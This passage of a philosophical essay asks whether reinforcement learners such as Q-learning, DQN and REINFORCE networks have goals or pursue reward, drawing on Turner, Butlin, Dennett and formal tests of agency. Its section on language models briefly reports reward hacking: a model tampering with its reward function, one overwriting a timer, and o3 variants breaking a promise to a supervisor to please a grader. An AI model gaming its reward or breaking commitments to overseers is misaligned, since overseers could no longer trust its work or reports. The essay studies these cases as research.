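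Q-learning also updates differently from REINFORCE. A win doesn't change a Q-learner's table if the table already fully predicted it, and an entry can rise before any reward arrives, as "take one from 4" did in the second sample game. So "Reward strengthens whatever led to it" describes REINFORCE better than Q-learning. Turner's more general claim, that reward acts on a program through updates, is true of both.

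### A Q-learner that meets the definition

The convergence theorem poses a more serious problem for Turner's view, because it guarantees that a Q-learner with a table will find the highest return, wherever it lies. Turner replies that if such a theorem applied to people, they would become drug addicts. The drugs' high reward would raise the value of every step towards them, however far away they were, until the person set off to get them. He argues that people escape this because they don't try everything, and that an AI that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. He concludes that the theorems don't apply to realistic agents.

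In a small game, though, an agent can soon try every option. Suppose the counter player has a third option when it faces four counters, a button that gives a reward of 2 and forfeits the game. The program has already learned to take one counter, and it moves at random a tenth of the time, so it will press the button by chance in about one game in 30. With a step size of 0.5, the first press raises the button's entry from 0 to 1. The entry for taking one counter approaches 1 but never reaches it, so from then on the program presses the button in every game unless a random move intervenes. It would keep pressing the button even if wins no longer earned any reward.

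By Turner's own definition, this program is a reward optimiser, at least in this game, because it reliably picks reward without winning over winning without reward. His essay sets tabular programs aside, so this doesn't contradict it. But it does mean that "reward is not the optimization target" doesn't hold for all reinforcement learning, and it fails most clearly for a Q-learner with a table.

Even so, the program doesn't represent reward as something to obtain. To do that, it would need to represent being paid as distinct from other outcomes, and choose actions in order to bring it about. The button's entry is a number attached to a pile and a move. It doesn't record where the payment comes from or when it will arrive, and the program can't use it to find another way of getting paid. If someone installed a second button that paid 5, its entry would start at 0, and the program wouldn't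 press it until a random move did so. A person who wanted the money and could read a sign saying "pays 5" would press it straight away.

The entries are estimates of return because of the way the updates correct them. After the updates stop, only their order affects play. The correct values for a pile of four are now 2 for the button, 1 for taking one and 0.5 for taking two. If someone changed them to 90, 7 and 3, the frozen policy would play the same moves. A person who found the frozen table without knowing its history couldn't tell whether its numbers were predictions of reward or mere preferences, like those in REINFORCE. Even for the learner, the case for saying it aims at reward rests on a prediction that the program can use only to rank moves.

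### What the learner never tries

Turner's point about exploration is stronger for DQN, which has no convergence guarantee. In reply to a critic, he pointed out that DQN learns only from experiences it has had. Those experiences depend on its policy, which depends on updates from earlier experiences, so training has no fixed path to the highest reward.

He gave the example of a program that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and could now go through a maze to reach a blueberry with a reward of 100. If the program could foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it might stay out of the maze to keep pursuing raspberries. Another commenter objected that a program able to predict this change could also predict the reward, and would go and get it.

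An ordinary Q-learner can do neither, because it doesn't predict its own updates or what lies in the maze. If its estimates favour raspberries, only random moves will take it to the blueberry. DQN makes a tenth of its moves at random, so with four actions to choose from, it makes any given lower-rated move 2.5% of the time. If the way through the maze takes five such moves in a row, it will succeed about once in a hundred million attempts. The greedy counter player that never tried taking one from four made the same mistake on a smaller scale. In these cases the program misses the higher reward even though it has no other aim to protect.

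### A network that follows reward after training

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that Turner's thesis fails even for policy-gradient methods. His example, which he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a choice between two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network without inputs learns by REINFORCE to pull the left lever. If its trainers then freeze the network and swap the rewards, it keeps pulling left, as Turner would predict.

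Now suppose that the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and that its training includes many such swaps. After a swap, it pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times, gets nothing, and changes to the other. Its weights are frozen throughout, so no update can explain the change. Gwern attributes it to a second learning algorithm that training has produced inside the network, which infers which arm now gives reward and pulls it. The trained network behaves as if it had a model of the world, even though REINFORCE, the algorithm that trained it, has none.

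The number of failures before the switch can follow from the odds that the arms have swapped. Suppose that the good arm gives a reward three times in four and the bad arm one time in four, and that there was a 1% chance that the arms swapped just before the current run of pulls. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 99. A failure is three times as likely on the bad arm as on the good one, so each failure triples the odds. After four failures they are 81 to 99, which still favours staying. After five they are 243 to 99, and an agent that wants the reward should switch. A network that gets as much reward as possible in training will come to behave as if it had done this calculation.

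This means we can't infer that nothing a training algorithm trains pursues reward just because the algorithm itself doesn't. It's less clear that the network has reward as its aim. Gwern himself notes that you could replace the network with a one-line rule that switches arms whenever recent rewards add up to too little. Unlike the frozen counter player, that rule responds to reward after training, but few people would say the rule wants anything.

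The example also depends on giving the agent its reward as an input. The counter player's only input is the pile, and DQN's is four frames of the screen, so neither has a record of past rewards to respond to. The effect is not limited to policy gradients, however, because a Q-learning network with a memory and access to its past rewards could in principle learn the same behaviour. Its actions would then depend on those rewards even with its weights frozen.

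### Language models and Turner's revisions

In a 2025 post, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that a program early in training has no thoughts about reward, so training has none to strengthen. Language models, however, first learn to predict huge amounts of text, some of it about AI systems that seek reward, so they already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Partly for this reason, he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

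Turner did not accept that "reward hacking" by language models had refuted him. The term covers both meeting a specification in an unintended way, such as writing a program that simply returns the answers its tests expect, and interfering with the reward signal itself. Turner says that nearly all the known cases are of the first kind, whereas his essay was about valuing the signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. One reader doubted that the distinction is so clear, and mentioned a model that was told to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a system that tampers with its reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task.

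*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that language models can come to follow reward. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to complete its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for an early version. This is good evidence that beliefs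 about the grader drove the late model's choices and that their influence grew during training, though it comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. It doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader for some further purpose. They also follow Turner in holding that a model can earn high reward consistently without representing reward at all. The counter player is such a program. It has no beliefs about a grader that documents could change, and it can find out which moves are rewarded only by making them and receiving the reward.

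## The view that learning from consequences gives the agent goals

Butlin argues that learning which moves lead to reward is enough to give a program goals, even when it has no beliefs about why those moves work. His argument starts from standards of success. A heart can pump well or badly because natural selection kept hearts for pumping blood, and that history gives them a function. There is no such standard for how a glacier moves. But a heart is not an agent, so Butlin looks for a more specific kind of history, one that gives a goal to a whole system rather than a function to one of its parts.

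### From Dretske's bird to DQN

He builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose that a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the bird gradually comes to peck whenever the state occurs. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is an action because it meets three conditions:

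- An internal state of the bird correlates with something in its surroundings, here red pellets.
- The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The third condition connects the behaviour to thought. If the state had not accompanied pellets, pecking would have brought no food and the habit would not have formed. So the state causes pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske is willing to call it a belief that a red pellet is there. The learning requirement excludes a thermostat, whose manufacturer built in the link between cold and heating. Butlin concedes that this requirement needs more defence than he gives it.

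He objects that systems without goals can meet the conditions. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity inside it comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training preserves the weights through which the pattern produces the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it performs a function, as the heart does, and doesn't seem to pursue anything.

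AlexNet's outputs don't affect which picture it receives next, and its training method couldn't exploit such an effect if there were one. Butlin therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value. It must use information about which inputs follow from which outputs, and work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

Q-learning, with or without a network, meets this condition because the update target includes the best Q-value of the next state. If γ were 0, the target would no longer include that value. The program would still learn to take the last two counters, but both entries for a pile of four would stay at 0, so it would have no basis for choosing an opening move. Changing this one number in the code would mean that the program was no longer an agent by Butlin's condition.

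The condition also excludes most programs that learn which of several levers gives the most reward, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation they face next. And it excludes a program that calculates the best moves from rules its programmers supplied, because that program hasn't learned anything. This second exclusion is awkward because it means that a planner that works out the whole counter game in advance has no goal, while a Q-learner that looks up two numbers does, even though many people would more readily say that the planner was trying to win.

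### Frozen policies, copies and replicas

Butlin considers two ways to define an agent. If an agent is anything that can learn the instrumental value of its outputs, an untrained Q-learner already qualifies, but a frozen policy doesn't. He prefers to define agents by their actions, and counts an output as an action if the program produces it because of past learning of the right kind. A Q-learner then becomes an agent gradually, as more of its moves result from learning, and it remains one after the updates stop. The frozen counter player, for example, takes one counter when four are left because that move led to reward in training.

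The same reasoning excludes a copy made by supervised learning. Someone could record what a frozen DQN does on a million screens and train a second network to give the same answers. The second network might play identically, but nothing in its training depended on what its own outputs led to. Instrumental value explains only why the recorded answers were good. Butlin reaches a similar verdict on "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. It would behave just like a person, but Butlin thinks it would not immediately be an agent, because it has no history of learning.

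A program's history arguably matters because it changes the explanation of what the program does. The counter player's three instructions could come from Q-learning, from supervised copying of another program, or from a programmer who had solved the game. If they came from Q-learning, the program takes one counter from four because of what happened when it made that move itself. Otherwise, the explanation lies in the other program's experience or the programmer's knowledge. The origin of the instructions makes no difference, though, to predicting how the program will play its next game.

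Butlin also argues that an account based only on what happens at the moment of choice would struggle to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. That is true, but the argument assumes that the two differ in agency. A critic could just as well conclude that a frozen DQN is no more an agent than AlexNet is.

Ordinary file copying makes Butlin's position harder to defend. He says his claims are about particular running systems, not algorithms in the abstract. If an engineer copies DQN's weights to a second computer, the new system has never played a game, and all the learning behind its weights took place in another system. The supervised copy also depends on learning about consequences that took place in another system. Butlin could reply that file copying transfers the weights that feedback preserved, whereas supervised learning builds new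 ones by a different process. But then whether a copy has goals would depend heavily on how it was made, even though the two copies may play every game the same way.

### Whether the goal is winning or reward

If a Q-learner's history gives it a goal, that goal might be winning, since every reward in the counter game came with a win. Butlin's treatment of functions supports this reading, because it says that the function of a feature is to produce the effect that caused it to persist. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though selection worked through the number of offspring. By analogy, the function of the high entry for "take one from 4" would be to set up a win, and reward would correspond to offspring.

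He defines a system's goal differently, as getting more of the feedback that its learning rules tend to increase. For a Q-learner, that feedback is reward. Together, his two definitions imply that the counter player contains entries whose function is to help it win, while the program as a whole has the goal of getting more reward.

The training games can't settle which description is better, but the update rule gives some support to the view that the program is after reward. If it had been rewarded for losing instead, it would have learned to lose, and with no rewards it would have learned nothing. But the bird would also have learned to peck at something else if that had tasted good, and we still say that it is after food rather than a signal in its brain. Butlin doesn't offer a principle for choosing between the two descriptions.

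An agent's training history is more informative about its goal when two candidate goals differed during training. Butlin simplifies when he describes DQN's reward as the game score. DQN was trained on clipped rewards, so its goal in Butlin's sense can't have been the score.

### Intention without prediction

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that model-free programs can both have goals and intend particular results, which are different things. Their interest is partly legal. Fraud, for example, generally involves an intent to deceive, so refusing to attribute intent to algorithms would make some laws unenforceable. They compare a Q-learner's choices to fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking, and point out that philosophers already accept that people can act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating.

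Ashton and Franklin use the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They suggest that a program wants X if it receives more reward for X than for other outcomes. Instead of a belief, it has a policy that came to favour the act because the act made X more likely in training. They admit that this may stretch "belief" too far, since a model-free program can't determine whether X is possible from its current state.

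Duff also offers a test that doesn't mention belief. An agent intends the effects without which it would, at the time, consider its act a failure. Ashton and Franklin propose a related test, based on disappointment, for programs that estimate value, but they don't develop it. In Q-learning, the obvious measure of disappointment is a negative prediction error, which occurs when the update target is below the current estimate.

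Suppose the counter player has learned the correct values. It wins by taking the last two counters, an action with a value of 1, but receives no reward. The error is 0 − 1 = −1, so the program is "disappointed". If it instead takes one counter from three, an action with a value of 0.5, and then loses but receives a reward of 1 by mistake, the error is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. By this test the learner intends to get reward, and winning matters only as the usual way of getting it.

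The measure is flawed because it compares results with expectations, while failure means falling short of an aim. Against a perfect opponent, every action from a pile of three has a value of 0, so the program loses without any error. A person who expects to lose may still be trying to win. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, discusses an assassin who shoots from so far away that a hit is very unlikely. If the shot does hit, the law still treats the killing as intentional. If a hit had a 1% chance and a reward of 1, the shot would have a value of 0.01, and a miss would produce an error of only −0.01. Judged by that error, the assassin would barely have intended to kill. The test also gives no result for a frozen policy, which no longer computes errors.

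Ashton and Franklin conclude that it may be possible to call a model-free program intentional only in conjunction with its training environment. The counter game shows why this is plausible. "From four, take one" is the best opening when wins are rewarded and one of two equally good openings when losses are rewarded, so we can't tell from the instruction alone whether the program makes the move to win or to lose. Someone who knows the training game can tell, because they know what the move led to and which result was rewarded. Their conclusion fits Butlin's use of history, although Ashton and Franklin reach it by asking what evidence a court should use.

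### Two formal definitions of intention

Ashton's earlier definition requires the agent itself to be able to estimate more. An agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe or infer the result, and could foresee by its own estimate that the act might cause it. The result must also be the agent's aim, either because the agent wants it or because the agent estimated that some alternative was less likely to cause it.

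The counter player comes close to meeting this definition. Its Q-values are also estimates of the chance of winning, and the estimate is higher for taking one counter from four than for taking two. But it has no estimate of how likely the move is to leave the opponent with three counters, so it can't have foreseen that result in Ashton's sense. Ashton says that model-free learners don't explicitly plan more than a period ahead, but do so implicitly because their expected rewards include information from later states.

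The last part of his definition seems too broad. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. Leaving the garage alone would have been less likely to destroy the car, so on a literal reading he directly intended to destroy it. Ashton defends the clause because it reflects how courts infer aims from conduct. He classes side effects that an agent knows are almost certain separately, as oblique intent, but the clause also counts many of those as directly intended.

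The garage fire comes from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, who define intention in a way that excludes the car. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative would make the alternative just as good. If the man were sure of the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start it. In symbols, with π for the policy the agent follows and π′ for an alternative, the main condition is

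E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π]

where E[U] is the expected utility. A further condition keeps out side effects by requiring that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough.

With four counters in the pile, taking one has a value of 1 and taking two has a value of 0.5. If taking two also guaranteed a win, its value would rise to 1, matching the value of taking one, so the program intends to win. The value of taking two would also rise to 1 if it left the opponent with three counters, so the program intends to leave three counters. By the same reasoning, it intends to receive the reward. But suppose a light flashed whenever the program took one counter. Making the light flash when the program took two would leave the value of taking two at 0.5, so the flash would be a side effect.

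The program can therefore intend to leave three counters, to win and to get reward, some as means to others. But we can only identify its ultimate goal if we already know the agent's utility, U. If U is reward, the program intends to win because winning brings reward, whereas if U is winning, the reward is a by-product that it doesn't intend. The definition leaves the choice of U to whoever writes down the model.

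Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention that does not assume a utility function. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if its policy changes when the outcome is fixed in advance. They apply it to a program that plays CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin. The program kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin.

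Under the behavioural definition, whether the counter player intends to win depends on what we test. If every move were guaranteed to win, the frozen policy would still take one counter from four, so it doesn't intend to win. A new learner trained under that guarantee might well settle on taking two instead. If we treat the whole training process as the agent, its policy can change, so it does intend to win. The definition thus brings us back to Ashton and Franklin's point about the training environment, at least for programs whose inputs don't reveal that the win is already certain.

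### Desire as a product of reward learning

Some philosophers think that reward learning also explains desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, without enjoying it or seeing any point in it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but he doesn't seem to want them on. The frozen counter player, with its three instructions, seems much like this man.

Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly respond with a reward theory of desire, which Pober (2024) sets out and amends in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. On their theory, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. The desire consists in the way the reward system is organised, so a person can have it while asleep. Whenever that system represents the desired thing, it helps to produce a learning signal. The man with the radios lacks this organisation,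 so he has no desire.

On this theory, a Q-learning agent that is still learning might have desires, because it updates in response to reward. A frozen policy receives no learning signal, so it would have no desires. Butlin distinguishes the two less sharply and counts the frozen policy as an agent with goals.

Pober thinks desire depends on the reward a system expects, not the reward it receives. He describes Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and feels disgust at the thought of them, but loves them when she tries them out of politeness. If desire depended on what her reward system would respond to, Marge would seem to have wanted frog legs all along. The counter player starts in her position. Before its first win, the reward rule already favours taking the last counter, but every entry in the table is 0. On Pober's view, the player would begin to desire something only when its estimates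 rose. But each estimate is for a move from a particular pile, so it would most likely desire to take two counters from two, or later one from four, rather than to win in general.

The counter player doesn't compute its own reward, which is a difficulty for both versions. In the animals Schroeder has in mind, the brain computes reward from its own representation of what is happening, whereas the counter player gets a number from a rule that its designer wrote. Haas (2023) draws attention to this difference in *The Evaluative Mind*, noting that nothing outside an animal gives it points for its actions, so its mind must assign rewards itself.

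Haas's own thesis is about valuation rather than desire. She argues that minds represent states of affairs as better or worse, as well as what they are like. Grinding coffee beans can have a high value for someone without being rewarding, because it leads to coffee. A Q-value is an evaluation of this kind. The move "take one from 4" can likewise have a high value without being rewarding itself, because of what it leads to. It is therefore reasonable to say that the program rates moves as better or worse, but this is a weaker claim than saying that it wants what they lead to.

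The step from reward to desire is also open to doubt. A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions his use of the word "reward", which can mean either what reinforces behaviour or being given something one desires. A theory of reward in the first sense reveals the nature of desire only if the two senses refer to the same thing. We can be sure only that a Q-learner receives reward in the first sense, since "reward" is simply the name of a number in its update rule.

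### What remains of trying to win

Butlin claims less than the word "goal" suggests. He says his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be what psychologists call goal-directed rather than habitual. He also doesn't equate goals with desires. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of Sorbonne Université lecture slides on his later work, he regards the goals of standard reinforcement learning agents as only implicit in their reward signals. He thinks desire requires considerably more, including a use in practical reasoning.

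Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes minimal agency from acting for reasons. Reinforcement learning systems in general plausibly have minimal agency, and those that use a model to search ahead could also act for reasons. If a program takes one counter because it predicts that this will leave three, it acts on a fact that counts in favour of the move. A Q-learner doesn't represent that fact, so it has only minimal agency.

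Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that even searching ahead is not enough for acting for reasons. In his view, it shows only that a system works out which outcomes are valuable and which actions lead to them. Acting for reasons would also require mental states that belong to the system, and perhaps an ability to reflect on its reasons and reject them. Dung rates agency along five dimensions, rather than setting a single threshold for it: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (how far a system affects the world without help), planning and intentionality.

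The counter player would rate higher on some of Dung's dimensions than on others. It is goal-directed in Dung's minimal sense, which requires only that attributing a goal to it helps to predict or explain its behaviour. It learns its moves instead of receiving them from a programmer, which counts towards autonomy. Its efficacy is low because it affects only a game. Dung follows Butlin in counting a learned sensitivity to instrumental value as the lowest level of planning, so the player has that level, but it has no intentionality. On this view, the question of whether it has goals has several compatible answers.

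Other philosophers require more for agency itself. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that an agent must be able to model what would follow from alternative actions, which rules out a Q-learner. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, holds that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent. A Q-learner partly fits this description, because each update moves an entry in its table closer to agreement with the entries for the next state.

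Butlin's account supports the claim that some of the program's moves can be mistakes by a standard that comes from its own learning. The greedy learner that won early by taking two from four, and never tried anything else, makes that move because of what it led to before. The move is a poor one, since taking one would bring more reward. A random exploratory move, by contrast, isn't an action at all on Butlin's definition, because learning doesn't explain it. So there is a fairly literal sense in which the greedy learner is trying and doing badly. It is doing badly at getting reward, which amounts to doing badly at winning only because its designer chose to reward wins. The ordinary idea of trying to win also includes having the win in mind, and neither Butlin nor anyone else discussed here has shown that a Q-learner does this.

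## The view that an observer attributes the goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a goal if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has that goal and acts sensibly to achieve it, even if it has nothing in mind. His standard example is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent could take the physical stance and work out what will happen in every circuit, which would take far too long. They could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions line by line, if they had a copy. Or they could take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, finding the best move in the position, and expecting the computer to make it.

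Someone who knows nothing about computers can still use the intentional stance to predict the moves of a good chess program. Dennett therefore calls the computer an "intentional system", but only in relation to somebody's attempts to explain and predict it. According to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, whether the system "really" has purposes is not the issue. On this view, it also doesn't matter how the program came to make its moves, which Butlin considered decisive. A learner, a frozen policy and a copy all have the goal if attributing it to them predicts their behaviour equally well.

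### Explaining three moves

Suppose an observer starts the frozen counter player once from each pile. It takes one counter from the pile of four, one from the pile of three and both from the pile of two. If it wants to win but errs one time in ten, the probability of these moves is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If it follows the rule "always take one" with the same error rate, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The moves are therefore nine times as likely if it wants to win as if it follows the rule.

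But the program could also be following a lookup table that lists exactly these three moves. With the same error rate, the moves have a probability of 0.729 under this explanation too. More games won't show whether the program is following the table or trying to win, because the same move is most likely from every pile either way. An observer's only reason to prefer one explanation is that it is simpler.

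One way to compare the simplicity of the explanations is by the probability each would have given the observed moves in advance. Three piles with two possible moves each allow eight tables. Someone who expected the program to follow a table, but didn't know which, would have had to treat all eight as equally likely and would have given the observed moves a probability of only 0.125. The win-seeker explanation specifies the moves beforehand and gives them a probability of 0.729, almost six times as high. With more games the ratio approaches eight to one but never exceeds it, because the observer soon knows which of the eight tables the program would have to be following.

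That is a modest lead, and it depends on the observer considering only one goal. An observer who also allowed for a program that wants to lose would have to divide their probability between the two goals, roughly halving the lead. If they allowed a separate goal for each table, such as the goal of following that table, the lead would disappear.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of comparison into a general test. An "agent" description gives the system a goal and predicts that it will take the best actions for that goal, with some errors, while a "device" description links inputs directly to outputs. The test starts with even odds between the two descriptions and updates them using Bayes' rule as the system acts.

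The experiments used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be either an agent with one of the balloons as its goal or a device that chose each step according to its previous step and whatever was directly in front of it. The device could follow any of more than 10¹⁴ sets of rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to one that it was an agent. The test can also detect a goal in clumsy behaviour. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, the odds were still almost 100,000 to one that it was an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

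On this view, an observer can also attribute a goal to a system that never looks ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature near the setting". The counter player, with its three instructions, is closer to the thermostat.

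This comparison understates what it takes to predict behaviour from a goal. "It wants to win at Go" predicts a move only for someone who can work out which moves are good, and that requires far more than those few words. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't count this calculation against the agent description. They suggest that if the test penalises devices for computing time, it should penalise complex goals more heavily to compensate.

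Because the test uses only behaviour, it gives the same result for a frozen counter player and for a learner that makes the same moves. A new learner moves mostly at random, which neither description predicts well. After 100 random steps in the grid, the probability that the triangle was a device was 0.92. But an observer could also describe the beginner as an agent that wants to win and doesn't know the game yet, since the general version of the test allows an agent to start out uncertain about its world.

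### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, says how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. The observer picks a goal and gives each outcome a utility. For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random policy that reaches that level, so that they assume nothing about the system except how successful it is. For a single choice, these policies have the form

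P(a) = e^(β × U(a)) / Σ e^(β × U(b))

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a and the sum covers every available action b. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The observer picks the β that best predicts the actual behaviour. With n available actions, the score is the average of log P(a) − log(1/n), added up over the system's decisions.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and chooses which way to go. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is log 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80% of the time, the score is 0.19.

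The frozen counter player makes a similar choice when it faces two counters. It always takes both, so its score for winning is 0.69. A fully trained learner that makes a tenth of its moves at random takes both 95% of the time and scores 0.49, while a beginner that moves at random scores 0. Freezing the trained program stops it exploring, which raises its score. A game that starts from four counters gives more evidence, because the program always makes an opening choice and half the time faces a second one. The frozen policy then scores 1.5 × 0.69, or about 1.04.

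The score stays the same if the reward for a win is 100 instead of 1, as it should. It also stays the same if the utilities are reversed, so a program that always wins gets the same score for the goal of losing as for the goal of winning. MacDermott and colleagues mention this oddity and suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

A more serious limitation is that the score cannot separate ends from means. The counter player affects its chance of winning only through the piles it leaves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the score for the intermediate steps is at least as high as the score for the final outcome, provided the observer considers every possible way of valuing each. So by this measure the player is at least as goal-directed towards leaving certain piles as towards winning. Reward accompanied every win in training, so reward and winning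 get exactly the same score there.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In an experiment on a windy grid beside a cliff, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because a program could more easily succeed without aiming at anything. It also depends on which goal the observer thinks to test for. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of making the moves it makes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and warn that a low score doesn't show that there is none.

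### Changing what actions do

A system can also behave well by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe will block it, but the rock wouldn't change shape to fit a wider pipe. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit, by contrast, would charge something else if its customers behaved differently. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this distinction in *Discovering Agents*, where they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They object that Orseau's test considers only what a system actually does, and so might mistake a system that behaves well by accident for an agent. They add that the test works poorly where there are few possible behaviours, because a short list of moves leaves little room for a simpler explanation. The eight-to-one limit in the counter game is an example.

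If the rules of the counter game change so that whoever takes the last counter loses, and a win still brings a reward of 1, a learner that keeps training and exploring will learn to take one counter when two remain and two when three remain. The frozen policy will keep taking both counters when two remain, and will lose every time. By this definition the learner is an agent and the frozen policy is not, whereas MacDermott's score puts them in the opposite order. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning generally, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces usually isn't.

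Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats similarly. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would do the wrong thing, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. The thermostat and its designers together therefore count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Butlin also looks to that process, but he counts the frozen policy as an agent in its own right because of its past, while they count it only as part of a larger system that could still change it.

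The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose an experimenter cut the connection between winning and reward, then changed which moves lead to a win. If the learner still adapted to the new way of winning, it would value winning for its own sake. A Q-learner would not adapt, because wins affect its updates only through reward. Reward is therefore its end, and winning is a means to it.

However, this result depends on the observer including reward among the variables. If their model of the game contained only moves, piles and results, the same procedure would identify winning as what the learner values, because the model would contain nothing further down the chain. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the choice of variables.

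Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. In another example, a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. A detailed model contains two agents, one aiming at accurate estimates and the other at a high estimate, while a coarser model contains a single agent that aims at reward. A Q-learner can be divided in much the same way, since its updates reduce prediction errors and its choices follow the highest Q-value. Whether it pursues accuracy, high Q-values or reward may therefore depend on the level of detail the observer chooses.

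MacDermott, who worked on both papers, and his co-authors later criticised this approach because it requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules by which other variables behave. Essentially the same model can contain an agent with these labels but not without them. They concede that testing a system under changed conditions might distinguish its true goals from goals that only fitted its earlier behaviour.

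### Many rewards, one policy

Working out a reward from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In an early paper on the problem, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that behaviour alone cannot identify the reward. If every reward is 0, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal. A reward of 0 everywhere is therefore consistent with any moves the counter player makes.

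Ruling out zero still leaves infinitely many possible rewards. Any reward that is higher for a win than for a loss makes the counter player's policy the best one. The best moves can also stay the same if the program gets an extra reward c each time it takes exactly one counter. From two counters, taking both is still best as long as c is below 1. From three, taking one has a value of 0.5 + 1.5c, because the program gets c immediately and has an even chance of taking the last counter for 1 + c. Taking two has a value of 0, so taking one is better if c is above −1/3. From four, taking one is better if c is above −1/2. The best moves are therefore the same for any c between −1/3 and 1, so a program given a small reward for taking one counter would play exactly like one given a small penalty.

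An observer who can attribute beliefs as well as goals has even more ways to interpret behaviour. The greedy learner that always takes two from four may look as if it doesn't care much about winning, but an observer could say that it wants to win and believes that taking one from four forfeits the game. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every policy without randomness is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and believed environment. It is always enough to suppose the system believes that even one departure from its actual behaviour would end all hope of success. Being optimal for some goal is therefore no sign that a system is an agent, and McGregor and colleagues point out that this challenges tests like Orseau's. They doubt that such contrived beliefs would ever help explain a real system, but their framework does not yet include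 a way to tell which attributions are better.

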